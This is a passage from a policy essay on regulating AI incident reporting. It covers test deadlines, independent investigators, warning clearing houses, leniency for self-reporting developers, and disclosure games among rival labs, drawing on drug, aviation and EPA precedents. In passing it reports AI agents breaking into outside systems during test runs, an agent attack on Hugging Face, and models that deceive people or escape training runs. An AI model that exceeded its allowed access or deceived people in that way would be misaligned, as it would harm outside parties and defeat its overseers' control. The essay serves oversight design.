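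- The firm decides. It makes a single request, and the regulator must then approve or reject on the evidence it has.
- The regulator can always send the firm back for more and has promised nothing about when it will be satisfied.
- The regulator commits at the start to approve once the evidence reaches a stated standard.

In an invented case, the public gains 1 if the regulator approves a safe product and loses 1 if it approves a flawed one, so the regulator breaks even at a 50 per cent chance of safety. The estimated chance starts at 40 per cent. Research is expensive enough that a firm aiming for 50 per cent would give up if the estimate fell to 10 per cent. Delay itself causes almost no loss. The figures below follow from the model's equations.

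| Who may end the research | Estimate needed for approval | Estimate at which the firm gives up | Safe products approved | Flawed products approved | Expected gain to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | 50% | 10% | 94% | 63% | 0 |
| The regulator, with no fixed standard | 98% | 50% | None | None | 0 |
| The regulator, with a standard fixed in advance | 78% | 20% | 66% | 12% | 0.19 |

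When the firm decides how long to research, it stops as soon as the regulator would approve the product, and half of the approved products are flawed. A regulator with no fixed standard does no better. The firm expects to be sent back for more research until the product is almost certainly safe, so if the chance of safety starts at 40 per cent, it never begins. Only a fixed standard leaves the public better off. Henry and Ottaviani prove that committing to a standard is never worse for either side than letting the regulator keep the right to ask for more evidence. The best standard is more lenient than the one an uncommitted regulator would demand, because leniency keeps the firm researching.

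The commitment is hard to keep. When the estimate reaches 78 per cent, more research is still free to the regulator and still reduces its mistakes, so it will be tempted to ask for another study. A firm that foresees this will not start the research. The standard therefore has to be in a law or a published rule that officials can't quietly revise.

Henry and Ottaviani also find that when research is expensive or delay causes large losses, letting the firm decide is best for society, counting the firm's profit as part of society's gain, because a demanding regulator makes firms abandon good products. In the table's example, this happens if approval is worth more than about 0.38 to the firm, with research costs in the same proportion to that value as before. The argument relies on a regulator that reads the evidence correctly and refuses approval when the estimate is below 50 per cent, which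 is difficult where tests predict real behaviour poorly.

Their history of American drug regulation follows the same three steps. In the early twentieth century, companies chose when to sell and doctors judged the evidence. In 1938, after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people, Congress required companies to submit safety data before marketing, and the FDA gradually gained power to demand more. Henry and Ottaviani interpret the 1962 reforms, which let the FDA set standards for each stage of testing, as the step towards commitment.

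For a model already in use, the more familiar danger is that the regulator keeps waiting, so the stopping rule is a deadline. The earlier example assumed a three-month test that was certain to give an answer. Suppose the test has only an even chance of giving one, and the regulator mitigates anyway if the deadline passes without an answer. The expected loss is then 15 from harm plus 30 from mitigation, or 45 in total, compared with 40 for mitigating immediately, so the regulator should act without the test. A three-month test is worth waiting for only if its chance of settling the question is above 75 per cent. The developer will tend to be optimistic about that chance, and a deadline limits the damage if the regulator believes the developer. Expected harm is 15 if the regulator stops after one inconclusive test, compared with 60 after four.

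A stopping rule can also specify the evidence that will trigger action. Wasil and colleagues want the government to include such triggers in its emergency plans. Fist and colleagues would define in advance the point at which automated AI research becomes too risky. They would then give developers who pass that point incentives to shift resources away from the most dangerous work. They are not sure that slowing AI down would do more good than harm, but they argue that their way of doing it will be impossible without preparation.

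### Investigators whom the developer does not choose

Deadlines don't help when nobody has noticed an incident, or when a developer meets its deadline but studies the wrong thing. Outside investigators can help in both cases.

Wasil and colleagues propose stationing auditors inside companies whose AI has national security implications, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. An inspector who sees the logs every day might notice a break-in before the company reports it, which would shorten the detection lag that accounted for most of the delay in 2026. Anthropic said in September that it planned to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to Scripps News.

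CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a permanent independent agency to investigate incidents after they happen. The agency would already have staff, powers and procedures, which would save the weeks that a company and a newly hired investigator would spend agreeing on terms. The investigations that followed the Hugging Face attack were voluntary and limited in scope. Kara says they produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered. Kara's rules on preserving data would also save time, because an investigator who arrives a month late could still reconstruct what happened. Better tracing of agents would have helped in July, when Hugging Face knew about the attack for days without knowing whose agents had carried it out.

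Finding the investigators is harder. Hashim noted in June, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, that median pay for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics ranges from $80,000 to $124,000, and that Anthropic pays an entry-level research economist nearly three times as much. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, though another writer has gone to California's Office of Emergency Services. Supporters of outside investigation propose training and regular emergency drills, which would make a small staff more useful but would not close the pay gap. A regulator with few experts will probably have to reserve independent investigations for the most serious cases and rely on common questions and short reports for the rest.

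An outside investigation can itself become a reason to wait. Irregular cited a continuing inquiry when it declined to discuss other clients, and an outside trial can come late if the firm writes the contract. The regulator can choose the investigator, the questions and the date, and can also ask for interim findings. What happens to the model in the meantime matters just as much. According to press reports that Hashim summarises, the White House told OpenAI in June 2026 not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, partly so that the government could finish building its own testing system. Officials approved customers one at a time, and OpenAI's chief executive hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. The government had not defined when the model would be safe to release, so OpenAI could not know what evidence would satisfy it. The government's slowness cost OpenAI sales but did not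 put the public at greater risk. If the model had already been on general release, the same unfinished tests would have prolonged any danger.

### Passing the warning to those who can act

A regulator that learns of a danger may not be able to fix it, because a hospital has to patch its own network and a rival developer has to check its own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, from an association of the leading developers, likewise calls for timely notice to "the right sets of actors".

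O'Brien and colleagues designed a clearing house for this purpose. It handles reports of dual-use capabilities, which are abilities of a model that could seriously threaten security or public health but may also help defenders. Finders, such as developers or independent researchers, send evidence of a new ability to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the important ones to defenders, the agencies and companies able to respond. The defenders analyse the threat and prepare while the information is still private, which gives them as much time as possible before the ability becomes public knowledge.

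In one example, a developer finds before release that its model is good at hacking. The government and the developer, working through the coordinator, use the model to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. A later memo published by the Federation of American Scientists places the coordinator in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

Unlike the other designs, the scheme addresses the delay that occurs when a report reaches an office with no power over the danger. Such a report could meet every deadline and still go no further, as a report to California about the Medicare break-in would have done. O'Brien and colleagues found that no agency was clearly responsible for some of the risks peculiar to AI, such as models that deceive people, so they want the president or Congress to name a lead agency for each group of defenders. Without a lead agency, the coordinator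 would have nobody to forward the warning to.

Industry has a partial equivalent. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to tell each other about exploitable flaws, threats to their models and worrying abilities. How they use the agreement is unclear, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a centre that would send standard reports from outside researchers to everyone a flaw affects. If such a centre had received Irregular's findings, it could have warned every developer that used the same test set-up.

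A clearing house also gathers the most dangerous information about AI in one place, where a spy or a careless official could release it. California's SB 53 addresses part of this problem. According to the text on CounselStack, it exempts developers' reports from public-records requests, and the annual summary that the Office of Emergency Services must publish from 2027 will be anonymous and omit trade secrets and security details. These rules keep journalists and competitors from getting the reports, but they don't stop a hacker, and a yearly summary is too slow to serve as a warning. The coordinator can reduce the risk by sending each defender only what it needs. A hospital, for example, needs to know which software to patch by Friday, but not how the model found the flaw.

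## The view that early reporters should be protected or rewarded

Confidentiality rules like California's spare a developer bad publicity, but a confidential report can still lead to a fine. The FTC sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic after both had disclosed incidents themselves, and a rival could conclude that it is safer not to report. Some researchers would therefore protect firms that report their own problems, as Kara suggests trying, or offer them leniency, meaning a reduced penalty. They want developers to keep looking for problems and to report them quickly.

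### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Regulators can't make a developer hand over the results of a test it never ran. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) examines the consequences using a model in which a firm can pay to learn how much harm its product does to customers. If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish favorable findings and withhold unfavorable ones. Customers are only somewhat suspicious of a firm that publishes nothing, because it may not have run the test.

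Suppose a product is equally likely to be harmless or dangerous. The firm earns 25 if customers know it is harmless, 1 if they know it is dangerous and 9 if nobody knows. These profits follow from a linear demand curve. Under compulsory disclosure, a firm that tests earns 13 on average, compared with 9 if it doesn't test, so the test is worth 4 to it.

Suppose instead that disclosure is voluntary, and that four firms in five can test and do so. Customers then put the chance that a silent firm's product is dangerous at five in six, and a silent firm earns 2.8. A firm that tests earns 25 if it discloses a good result and 2.8 if it hides a bad one. That averages 13.9, so the test is worth 11.1. The test is worth more in this case partly because the firm can hide a bad result and partly because an untested firm wants to escape suspicion.

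The table shows the effect on society, counting customers' benefits and firms' profits, less the harm and the cost of testing.

| Cost of a test | Firms that test if disclosure is compulsory | Firms that test if it is voluntary | Social welfare, compulsory | Social welfare, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 80% | 15.9 | 15.1 |
| 4.5 | None | 80% | 13.5 | 13.9 |
| 6 | None | 80% | 13.5 | 12.7 |

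When tests are cheap, firms run them whether disclosure is mandatory or voluntary, and mandatory disclosure is better because customers also learn about bad results. When a test costs 4.5, mandatory disclosure stops all testing, which leaves society worse off. When a test costs 6, voluntary disclosure leads firms to spend more on tests than the information is worth. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better, but they found no simple condition that determines which.

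The model gives a regulator good reason to worry about discouraging testing, but much less reason to make disclosure voluntary. The voluntary rule helps only by producing more good news, while a regulator that suspects a danger needs the bad news, which firms hide. Customers in the model also suffer the harm themselves and can refuse to buy, whereas a company that an AI agent breaks into was never a customer and could not protect itself that way.

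Charnock and colleagues report that METR has the same worry about pressure on AI developers to publish details of their internal practices. They reply that outside reviewers can keep their findings confidential, which also tends to make a company more open with the reviewers.

A more direct answer is to require testing as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could perfectly control what firms investigate, it should also make them disclose what they find. In the EU, Article 55 already requires both testing, including simulated attacks, and incident reports.

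Regulators may have difficulty knowing which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American bicycle makers, who had to test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and did not have to test how long the brake cables would last. An AI developer could likewise run every required test but skip an optional one that it expected to fail. A duty to test therefore works best for dangers that somebody has already thought of.

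### A smaller fine for owning up

Suppose a firm that conceals a violation has a 30 per cent chance of being caught and fined $100 million, so concealment costs it $30 million on average. If the regulator charges $29 million to any firm that confesses, confessing is cheaper. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, point out that this hardly weakens deterrence, because a violation still costs the firm about as much as before.

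Self-reporting also saves the regulator work. Suppose 40 of 100 firms have broken a rule and the regulator inspects 30 per cent of firms at random. If no one confesses, it inspects 30 firms. If all 40 confess, it inspects only 30 per cent of the remaining 60, or 18 firms. Risk-averse firms benefit too, because they face a known penalty instead of an uncertain one.

But the discount must be larger when detection is less likely. If a firm has a 3 per cent chance of being caught and fined $100 million, it will confess only if the reduced fine is $3 million or less, and the violation then costs it almost nothing. Leniency therefore can't make up for weak detection, and a regulator that wants confessions still needs inspectors, whistleblowers or good logs.

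Kaplow and Shavell also assume that a firm knows what it has done, which was often untrue of AI developers in 2026. If the law punishes only developers that knew about an incident, one that never looks for incidents pays nothing, so even a heavily discounted fine for confessing gives it a reason not to look. To reverse that incentive, the penalty for missing an incident that reasonable monitoring would have caught must exceed the penalty for finding and reporting it.

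### Two developers with the same flaw

When two developers share a flaw, a regulator can use each one's fear that the other will report it. Suppose both know about the flaw and each is deciding whether to report it. If both stay silent, each has a 30 per cent chance of a $100 million fine, so each expects to pay $30 million. If only one reports, it pays $20 million, and its report exposes the other, which pays $100 million. If both report, the first pays $20 million and the second pays $80 million. Each has an even chance of being first, so each expects to pay $50 million.

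| Developer's choice | Expected fine if the rival stays silent | Expected fine if the rival reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 30 | 100 |
| Report, when the first reporter pays 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Report, when the first reporter pays 40 | 40 | 60 |

If the first reporter's fine is 20, reporting is cheaper for each developer, whatever its rival does. Both therefore report and expect to pay 50, although both would have paid less if neither had reported. This is a prisoner's dilemma whose outcome benefits the public.

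If the first reporter's fine is raised to 40, a developer that trusts its rival to stay silent will prefer to stay silent too, because silence costs it 30 and reporting costs 40. The same is true for the rival, so mutual silence becomes stable, although mutual reporting is stable as well. Which one occurs depends on how much the developers trust each other to stay silent. If *q* is the chance that the rival reports, reporting costs 40 + 20*q* on average and silence costs 30 + 70*q*, so a developer should report if it thinks *q* is above 20 per cent.

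That threshold is low, but an AI developer's estimate of *q* might still fall below it, because the developer often won't know whether its rival has the flaw. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival has the flaw, a 50 per cent chance that a rival with the flaw has noticed it, and a 75 per cent chance that a rival that has noticed it will report. Then *q* is about 19 per cent, and the developer keeps quiet. At a fine of 20, it would report whatever it believed about its rival. More generally, Landeo and Spier (2020), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency*, find that the strongest deterrent gives larger discounts to those who report earlier.

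### The race in the laboratory

Landeo and Spier (2018), in *Ordered Leniency*, tested the idea on 288 students from universities in the Boston area. Software paired the students anonymously. Each pair could agree to commit an unnamed "act" that earned both players tokens worth real money. If they went ahead, each had 90 seconds to decide whether to report it. The full fine was 900 tokens. If neither reported, they had a 40 per cent chance of being caught, but if one did, the other's chance rose to 90 per cent.

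A third of the students played with a strong discount, a third with a mild one and a third with none. The second player to report always paid in full. After five practice rounds, one round counted.

| | Strong discount | Mild discount | No discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reporter's fine | 300 | 420 | 900 |
| Players who reported | 90% | 76% | 6% |
| Average time taken to report | 2.1 seconds | 2.7 seconds | 16.8 seconds |
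| Players caught | 99% | 96% | 53% |
| Average fine paid | 588 | 638 | 476 |
| Pairs that did not commit the act | 19% | 17% | 27% |

The discounts produced a race to report, and they raised the average fine because nearly everyone was caught. Under the mild discount, mutual silence was stable, as it is with the fine of 40 in the example of the two developers, but only 5 per cent of the pairs that committed the act stayed silent together.

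The last row shows no statistically significant difference between the groups in how many pairs committed the act, although the theory predicted that discounts would deter more of them. Landeo and Spier suspect that many players overestimated their chance of reporting first and so expected a smaller fine than they were likely to get. A developer confident in its lawyers might make the same mistake. The experiment supports leniency as a way to get firms to disclose what they know, but not as a way to make them more careful.

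AI companies are also harder to set against each other than strangers who can't communicate. Landeo and Spier say the mild discount works when wrongdoers distrust each other enough. The leading developers' executives and safety staff meet regularly, and each company would expect to deal with the others for years, so a regulator relying on a race to report would be wise to offer the strong discount.

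A race to report first may produce poor reports, since a firm could submit vague suspicions just to be first. Competition authorities, which have long offered leniency to members of price-fixing cartels, let a firm reserve its place with a short notice and then set a deadline for the evidence. The same arrangement would suit AI incidents, with a developer filing a short report followed by a full one.

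### When the flaws are unrelated

The race to report depends on one developer's report exposing the other. In the experiment, a partner's report more than doubled a silent player's chance of being caught. If two developers have unrelated flaws, one developer's report doesn't help the regulator catch the other, whose expected fine for silence stays at 30.

With the original fines of 20 for the first reporter and 80 for the second, a developer that expects its rival to stay silent should still report, because reporting would cost 20 and silence 30. But a developer that expects its rival to report should now stay silent, because reporting would cost 50 on average and silence only 30. The likely result is one report and one concealed flaw. Charging the second developer more would also be unfair, since it had no way of knowing that it was in a race.

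For unrelated flaws, a regulator does better with Kaplow and Shavell's flat discount, which gives every reporter the same reduced fine. The regulator and the developers often won't know at first whether a flaw is shared, so the regulator could promise everyone the flat discount and give an extra reduction to the first firm whose report leads it to the same flaw at another firm. The extra reduction would reward useful information without punishing a firm for being second to report when its problem is a separate one.

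### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding an air traffic clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

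The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had good reason not to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System has received well over a million reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others.

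Under an FAA advisory circular, the agency does not fine or suspend someone who broke a rule inadvertently, has had no violation in the past five years, and can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the event or of becoming aware of it. The FAA may still record the violation, and the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA removes names before it adds a report to its database, and a federal regulation bars the FAA from using the reports for enforcement, except those about accidents or crimes.

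The programme clearly produced reports, but its effect on mitigation is harder to establish. NASA's analysts screen the reports for urgent hazards and alert whoever can deal with them, such as an airport with confusing runway markings, but they cannot order a repair. Flying became much safer in the following decades, but other changes contributed. For example, within weeks of the Dulles crash, the FAA ordered airlines to install an alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, a measure that did not depend on people reporting their own mistakes.

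The scheme would need changing for AI. It protects individuals rather than airlines, so the closest equivalent would protect an engineer who reports a mistake in setting up a test. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, call for a similar attitude inside companies, where those who look for flaws would practice "blameless transparency" about blind spots. Anonymity would also be much weaker than it is among hundreds of thousands of pilots, because a detailed account of an agent escaping from a large training run could have come from only a few companies.

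### Chemical companies and their old studies

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried offering leniency to companies rather than individuals. Since 1977 the Toxic Substances Control Act has required chemical firms to tell the agency immediately when they obtain information suggesting that a chemical poses a substantial risk. By 1991 the agency suspected that firms held many studies they should have submitted. When it launched its Compliance Audit Program, the EPA (1991) wrote that companies had complained that very high penalties discouraged them from searching their old files. The law then allowed a fine of up to $25,000 for each day of a violation, so the fine for a single study ten years overdue could in theory reach about $91 million.

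The programme replaced this threat with fixed payments. A company that signed up would audit its files and pay $15,000 for each late study of effects on humans and $6,000 for each other late study, up to $1 million in total. About 120 companies took part and submitted more than 10,000 studies and reports.

The cap mattered as much as the penalty for each study. A company reached it after 67 human studies or 167 others, and further studies carried no additional penalty. A company with a large backlog therefore had no financial reason to hold back the worst items once it had begun. The agency later used a similar design with Hewlett-Packard, which agreed to audit its facilities in return for set penalties and a cap of $600,000. The audit found enough violations for the company to pay the full amount, according to the EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*.

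An audit of decades of files could itself have become a reason for delay. In a further notice that April, the EPA (1991) gave companies more time but urged them to submit each study as soon as they decided it was reportable. It accepted a large volume of records as a good reason for needing longer, but not a late start, and would look unfavourably on an extension request from a company that had submitted nothing by 29 November.

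The programme succeeded in obtaining documents, but there is much less evidence that it made anyone safer. In October 1991, while companies were still searching their files, a federal appeals court struck down most of the agency's ban on asbestos. The agency completed no further ban on an existing chemical under the same provision for more than 25 years. It had obtained thousands of warnings at about the time it lost much of its ability to act on them. An AI regulator without the power to restrict a model could be in the same position.

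The programme did not bring out everything. As early as 1981, DuPont had studied PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, in pregnant workers and their babies, and had found direct evidence that it crossed the placenta. The agency learned of this about twenty years later, from documents sent by a lawyer opposing the company. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty for withholding this and other information. Paying $15,000 a study is attractive only to a company that expects the regulator to find the study anyway, or that has little to lose when the contents become known.

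A later EPA policy more plausibly led to mitigation. It reduced or waived penalties for companies that found, disclosed and corrected their own violations. By April 1996, 53 companies had come forward and the agency had settled with 13, waiving all penalties for 12 of them, according to the EPA's *Audit Policy Update* (1996). One company disposed of 65 unsafely stored large capacitors containing over 195 pounds of PCBs, a group of toxic and long-lasting chemicals. The agency chose this example itself, but it shows a company removing a hazard as well as reporting it.

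### Does protection excuse late reporting?

Critics of leniency can point out that the 1991 programme let companies that had broken the law for years settle for a modest fee. Companies that had reported on time may have lost sales while these rivals kept selling. Firms that expect another amnesty also have a reason to wait for it before reporting. The agency called the programme a one-time offer, presumably to discourage this, but a regulator can't easily prove that it will never make another.

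The alternative is to rely on heavy penalties for concealment. GlaxoSmithKline paid $3 billion in 2012 to settle charges that included withholding safety data on Avandia, a diabetes drug, and Toyota paid $1.2 billion over its handling of cars that accelerated unintentionally. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, show why such penalties bring out only some bad news. If investors believed that firms always disclosed bad news at once, they would take silence as proof that all was well and bid up a silent firm's shares. A firm with bad news would then profit from silence, so in equilibrium firms disclose it only some of the time.

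Whistleblowers don't eliminate concealment either. In an extension of the model, a whistleblower decides whether to investigate in return for a reward. Some concealment remains however large the penalty, because a whistleblower would gain nothing by investigating if nobody had anything to hide. Heavy penalties are still useful, because a reduced penalty gives developers little reason to report early unless the full penalty is high.

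A better answer to the critics is to shrink the discount the longer a developer waits to report. Suppose a developer knows of a flaw and can report it at any point for a reduced fine of $20 million. Each month there is a 3 per cent chance that somebody else will expose the flaw, in which case the developer pays $100 million. Waiting a month adds only 0.03 × $80 million = $2.4 million to its expected fine. If an unrestricted model earns it an extra $4 million a month, it will wait, and it will face the same choice the next month and wait again. If the reduced fine instead rises by $5 million for every month of delay, waiting a month adds about $7.3 million to the expected fine, more than the $4 million it would gain, so the developer reports at once.

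The aviation programme applies this rule more strictly, because its protection ends after ten days. The EPA's final self-policing policy, which took effect in January 1996, also gave companies ten days from discovery to disclose a violation, and normally 60 days to correct it. The policy excluded violations that had caused serious actual harm. The agency could waive the punitive part of a fine and still recover whatever the company had gained from the violation.

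That last condition deals with strategic delay most directly. A developer that earned $4 million a month by postponing a restriction would have to give the money back, even if confessing spared it every other penalty. A leniency agreement should also require the developer to hand over its records of when it first learned of the flaw, and should withdraw the leniency if those records proved false.

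## Do several developers bring the facts out sooner?

The four views differ over what a regulator gains from having several developers to ask. One is to offer leniency to the first developer to report, relying on rivalry to bring out the facts. Another is to ask every developer the same questions and check their answers against each other. Supporters of cooperation would rather have the developers work together. People who worry about strategic delay expect developers to share an interest in saying little.

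Rivalry brings facts out sooner when a developer can discover a fact about a rival and gains from making it public. Many flaws in a single company's public model meet both conditions. But a developer doesn't gain from exposing a flaw that every developer shares, and it can't discover a problem in a model that only the rival can use.

### Who wants the truth known?

A regulator can sometimes get the facts from just one developer. Suppose it asks how many outside systems a developer's models have broken into. The developer can prove the true number but can't fake a different one, and the regulator assumes the worst of any vague answer. If the developer says "fewer than ten", the regulator assumes nine, so a developer with eight or fewer break-ins prefers to prove its exact number.

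Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that a decision-maker may not need competing sources if it is sceptical enough, knows which facts matter and understands what the source wants. If it is naive or poorly informed, competition does not generally bring out all the facts, but it can do so when the sources' interests are sufficiently opposed or when the decision-maker is trying to serve the sources' own welfare. A regulator's aim is to protect the public rather than the developers, so it would have to rely on the developers' interests being opposed.

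*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) restates one of the 1986 results, that all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one source wants it known. Two developers, A and B, may or may not have a flaw.

| What is true | Who wants the regulator to know |
|---|---|
| Neither has the flaw | Both |
| Only A has it | B |
| Only B has it | A |
| Both have it | Neither |

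The condition fails in the case that matters most here, when both developers have the same flaw. A shrewd regulator could still infer the shared flaw from their silence, because at least one developer would have spoken up if only one or neither had it. But this inference requires each developer to know about the flaw and to be able to prove whether its rival has it, and in 2026 developers were often silent because nobody had noticed a problem.

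### When each firm can test only its own product

Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example in which competition reduces disclosure. Two companies each sell a drug that works for 20 per cent of patients. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work for them. Each company chooses whether to let patients find out if its drug works for them.

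| | Share of patients each company wins |
|---|---|
| Neither reveals | 25% each |
| One reveals | 20% for the company that reveals, 40% for the other |
| Both reveal | 34% each |

Both companies would do better if both revealed, but each does better by staying silent whatever the other does. So neither reveals, and the cautious patients never buy. If the companies colluded, they would tell patients more.

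The result changes if each company can also test the other's drug. Each then gains by exposing the cases where its rival's drug fails, and full disclosure becomes an equilibrium. The general condition is that each source, whatever the others do, can by itself produce any more informative result that all the sources could produce together. Gentzkow and Kamenica call this "Blackwell-connected". They prove that under this condition, competition never leaves the audience with less information than collusion would, whatever the sources want. Without it, competition does worse than collusion for some combinations of the sources' interests.

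A developer can test a rival's public chatbot much as an outside researcher would, but it can't test models the rival uses only internally or read the rival's monitoring logs. Competition should therefore reveal more about products on sale than about internal use, where the regulator already has the least information.

The theorem also assumes that tests cost nothing, that everyone sees the results, that the sources choose their tests simultaneously and that none of them knows anything in advance. Real developers break all four assumptions. If tests are expensive, each developer would like another to pay for them. If developers disclose in turn, all may stay quiet because each expects its own disclosure to lead the others to disclose more. The theorem also assumes that nobody can hide useful information among useless documents, which is unlikely to hold for a regulator with a small staff.

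### How much does each extra source add?

*Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) shows that when identical firms compete for a customer, each firm discloses more as the number of firms grows. Disclosure becomes complete only as that number approaches infinity, whereas a handful of developers make the most capable AI models. *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (2021) found in the laboratory that adding a second source led the first to send clearer signals, and the recipient earned more. Together, the two sources still did not reveal everything, although the theory predicted they would.

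The added source also needs enough capacity to make a difference. In the earlier example of selective updates, conditions were good a third of the time, and a sender gave ten updates a month in good conditions and one in bad. Gundogan and Bastopcu (2026), in *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders*, add an opponent who wants the audience to believe that conditions are bad. Both senders can only report truthfully. The figures below apply their formulas to the same example.

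| Updates a month the opponent can send | What the opponent does | Time the audience believes conditions are good | Time the audience is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays silent | 61% | 67% |
| 2 | Reports bad conditions | 50% | 77% |
| 11 | Reports bad conditions | 33% | 90% |

The weak opponent stays silent because its reports would help the first sender. The first sender has to report some bad conditions itself, or the audience will stop listening. If the opponent reported them instead, the first sender could use its whole capacity for good news. A small safety group that can check a developer's claims only occasionally might face the same problem, at least with an audience this trusting. The gain in the last two rows comes from opposed interests rather than the larger number of updates, because a single sender with the combined capacity of both would leave the audience no better informed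 than before.

### Comparing the answers

A regulator can learn from several developers even if none of them wants to expose another, because it can check their answers against each other. For example, Anthropic found three break-ins in its review of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. Suppose another developer reports 500,000 similar runs and no break-ins. At Anthropic's rate, it should have found about 11, and the chance of finding none is about one in 40,000. Its models may be safer, but it may also have looked less carefully, so the regulator has good reason to ask how it searched.

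A report of no incidents in 50,000 runs would be weak evidence of a lower rate, because a developer with the same rate would find none 35 per cent of the time. It would take about 141,000 runs to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. Even then the comparison is rough, because three incidents are too few to establish a rate and no two developers run the same tests.

Regulators can also compare two parties' lists to estimate how many incidents both left out. Suppose a developer documents 12 break-ins during a contractor's tests, the contractor documents 10, and 8 appear on both lists, making 14 in all. If each party missed incidents independently, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, so one break-in is probably missing from both lists. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, using the number of fish from a first catch that turn up in a second. The method fails if the two parties agreed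 on what to leave out, because their lists would then overlap almost perfectly and the estimate would be too low.

Comparisons also need common units. A developer that reports that outside experts spent 1,000 hours attacking its model may have learned less than one that reports 300 hours. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes weighting each hour by the tester's independence and access. With his illustrative weights, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts as 1 and an hour with ordinary outside access as 0.2. If the testers are equally independent, 1,000 hours with ordinary outside access count as 200, fewer than 300 hours with full access.

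### Companies that shared a software flaw

The closest real-world evidence on competition and shared flaws comes from software, where one faulty component can end up in many companies' products. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) measured how long companies took to release a patch, an update that repairs a flaw. They compared flaws that affected different numbers of companies and found that competition influenced patching times through two effects, one from direct rivals with the same flaw and one from companies in other markets that shared it.

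The second effect is informative because those companies don't compete for customers. One plausible explanation is that attackers can study the first company's patch, work out what it repairs, and attack everyone who hasn't patched yet. An AI developer that fixes a shared weakness could put the same pressure on the others if outsiders can see the fix.

Jo (2024), in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, studied the patches that web browser companies released between 2009 and 2018 and found that companies responded faster when the market was more concentrated, though the effect weakened when one company became excessively dominant. Browsers are free and earn money from advertising, so a company with many users may have had more to lose from a security failure. This finding differs from that of Arora and colleagues but doesn't contradict it, because they counted the companies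 that shared a flaw, while Jo measured concentration in one market. Still, Jo's result is a reason not to assume that more developers would automatically mean faster fixes.

Both studies measured repair, not disclosure. A software company often hears about a flaw from an outside researcher who intends to publish it, so the company can't keep it secret for long. An AI developer that finds a problem in its own internal logs faces no such deadline.

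### Waiting for somebody else to speak

A silent developer could be hiding something, or it might not have found out yet. *The Asset Pricing Implications of Plausible Deniability* (Back, Carlin and Kazempour, 2021) studies companies that benefit from this ambiguity. Each company learns its own value at a random time and can then announce it or stay quiet. Investors gradually lower the price of a silent company because it becomes less likely that the company still doesn't know its value.

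In an example with one company, investors expect it to be worth 100, with a standard deviation of 15, and the company will learn its value at some point during the year. If interest and investors' dislike of risk are ignored, the model prices a silent company at about 96 at mid-year and 86.5 after nine tenths of the year. A company that learns in January that it is worth 90 therefore stays silent until late October, when its price has fallen to 90.

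A second company gives the first another reason to wait. If their values are correlated, good news from one raises the price of the other, so a company with mildly bad news may wait, hoping its rival will announce something better. This extra incentive disappears if the values are unrelated, because the rival's news is then irrelevant, or if they are identical, because the rival's news then reveals both values. It is strongest when the values are partly correlated. Developers are probably in that position, because their models' errors overlap a great deal but not completely.

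By contrast, when one company announces relatively bad news, the other tends to disclose sooner. Back and colleagues took this idea from Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, who in 2011 modelled one company whose value was correlated with a public announcement. In that model, a company discloses good news early and bad news late, but a bad public announcement leads it to disclose sooner, so announcements cluster after bad news.

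In July 2026, OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic published its own incidents nine days later. Anthropic found them only in the review that followed OpenAI's announcement, so it had not been holding back known bad news until another developer disclosed some, even though the timing looks like such a cluster.

The first developer to speak also takes a risk that others learn from. *Who goes first?* (Wagner 2018) describes several people considering the same uncertain investment. Whoever invests first reveals the return to everyone, so each has a reason to let somebody else go first. Wagner gives the example of MCI, a telephone company that spent heavily in the 1960s fighting for access to AT&T's network and won a ruling that helped many other companies. Similarly, the first developer to report a new kind of incident learns at its own risk how regulators and the press will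 respond, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when the FTC sent them its demands.

Wagner also finds that when some people are much better informed than others, the poorly informed tend to act first while the well informed wait. A regulator would want the developer with the best monitoring to report first, because its report would be the most useful.

### Saying just enough to avoid a rule

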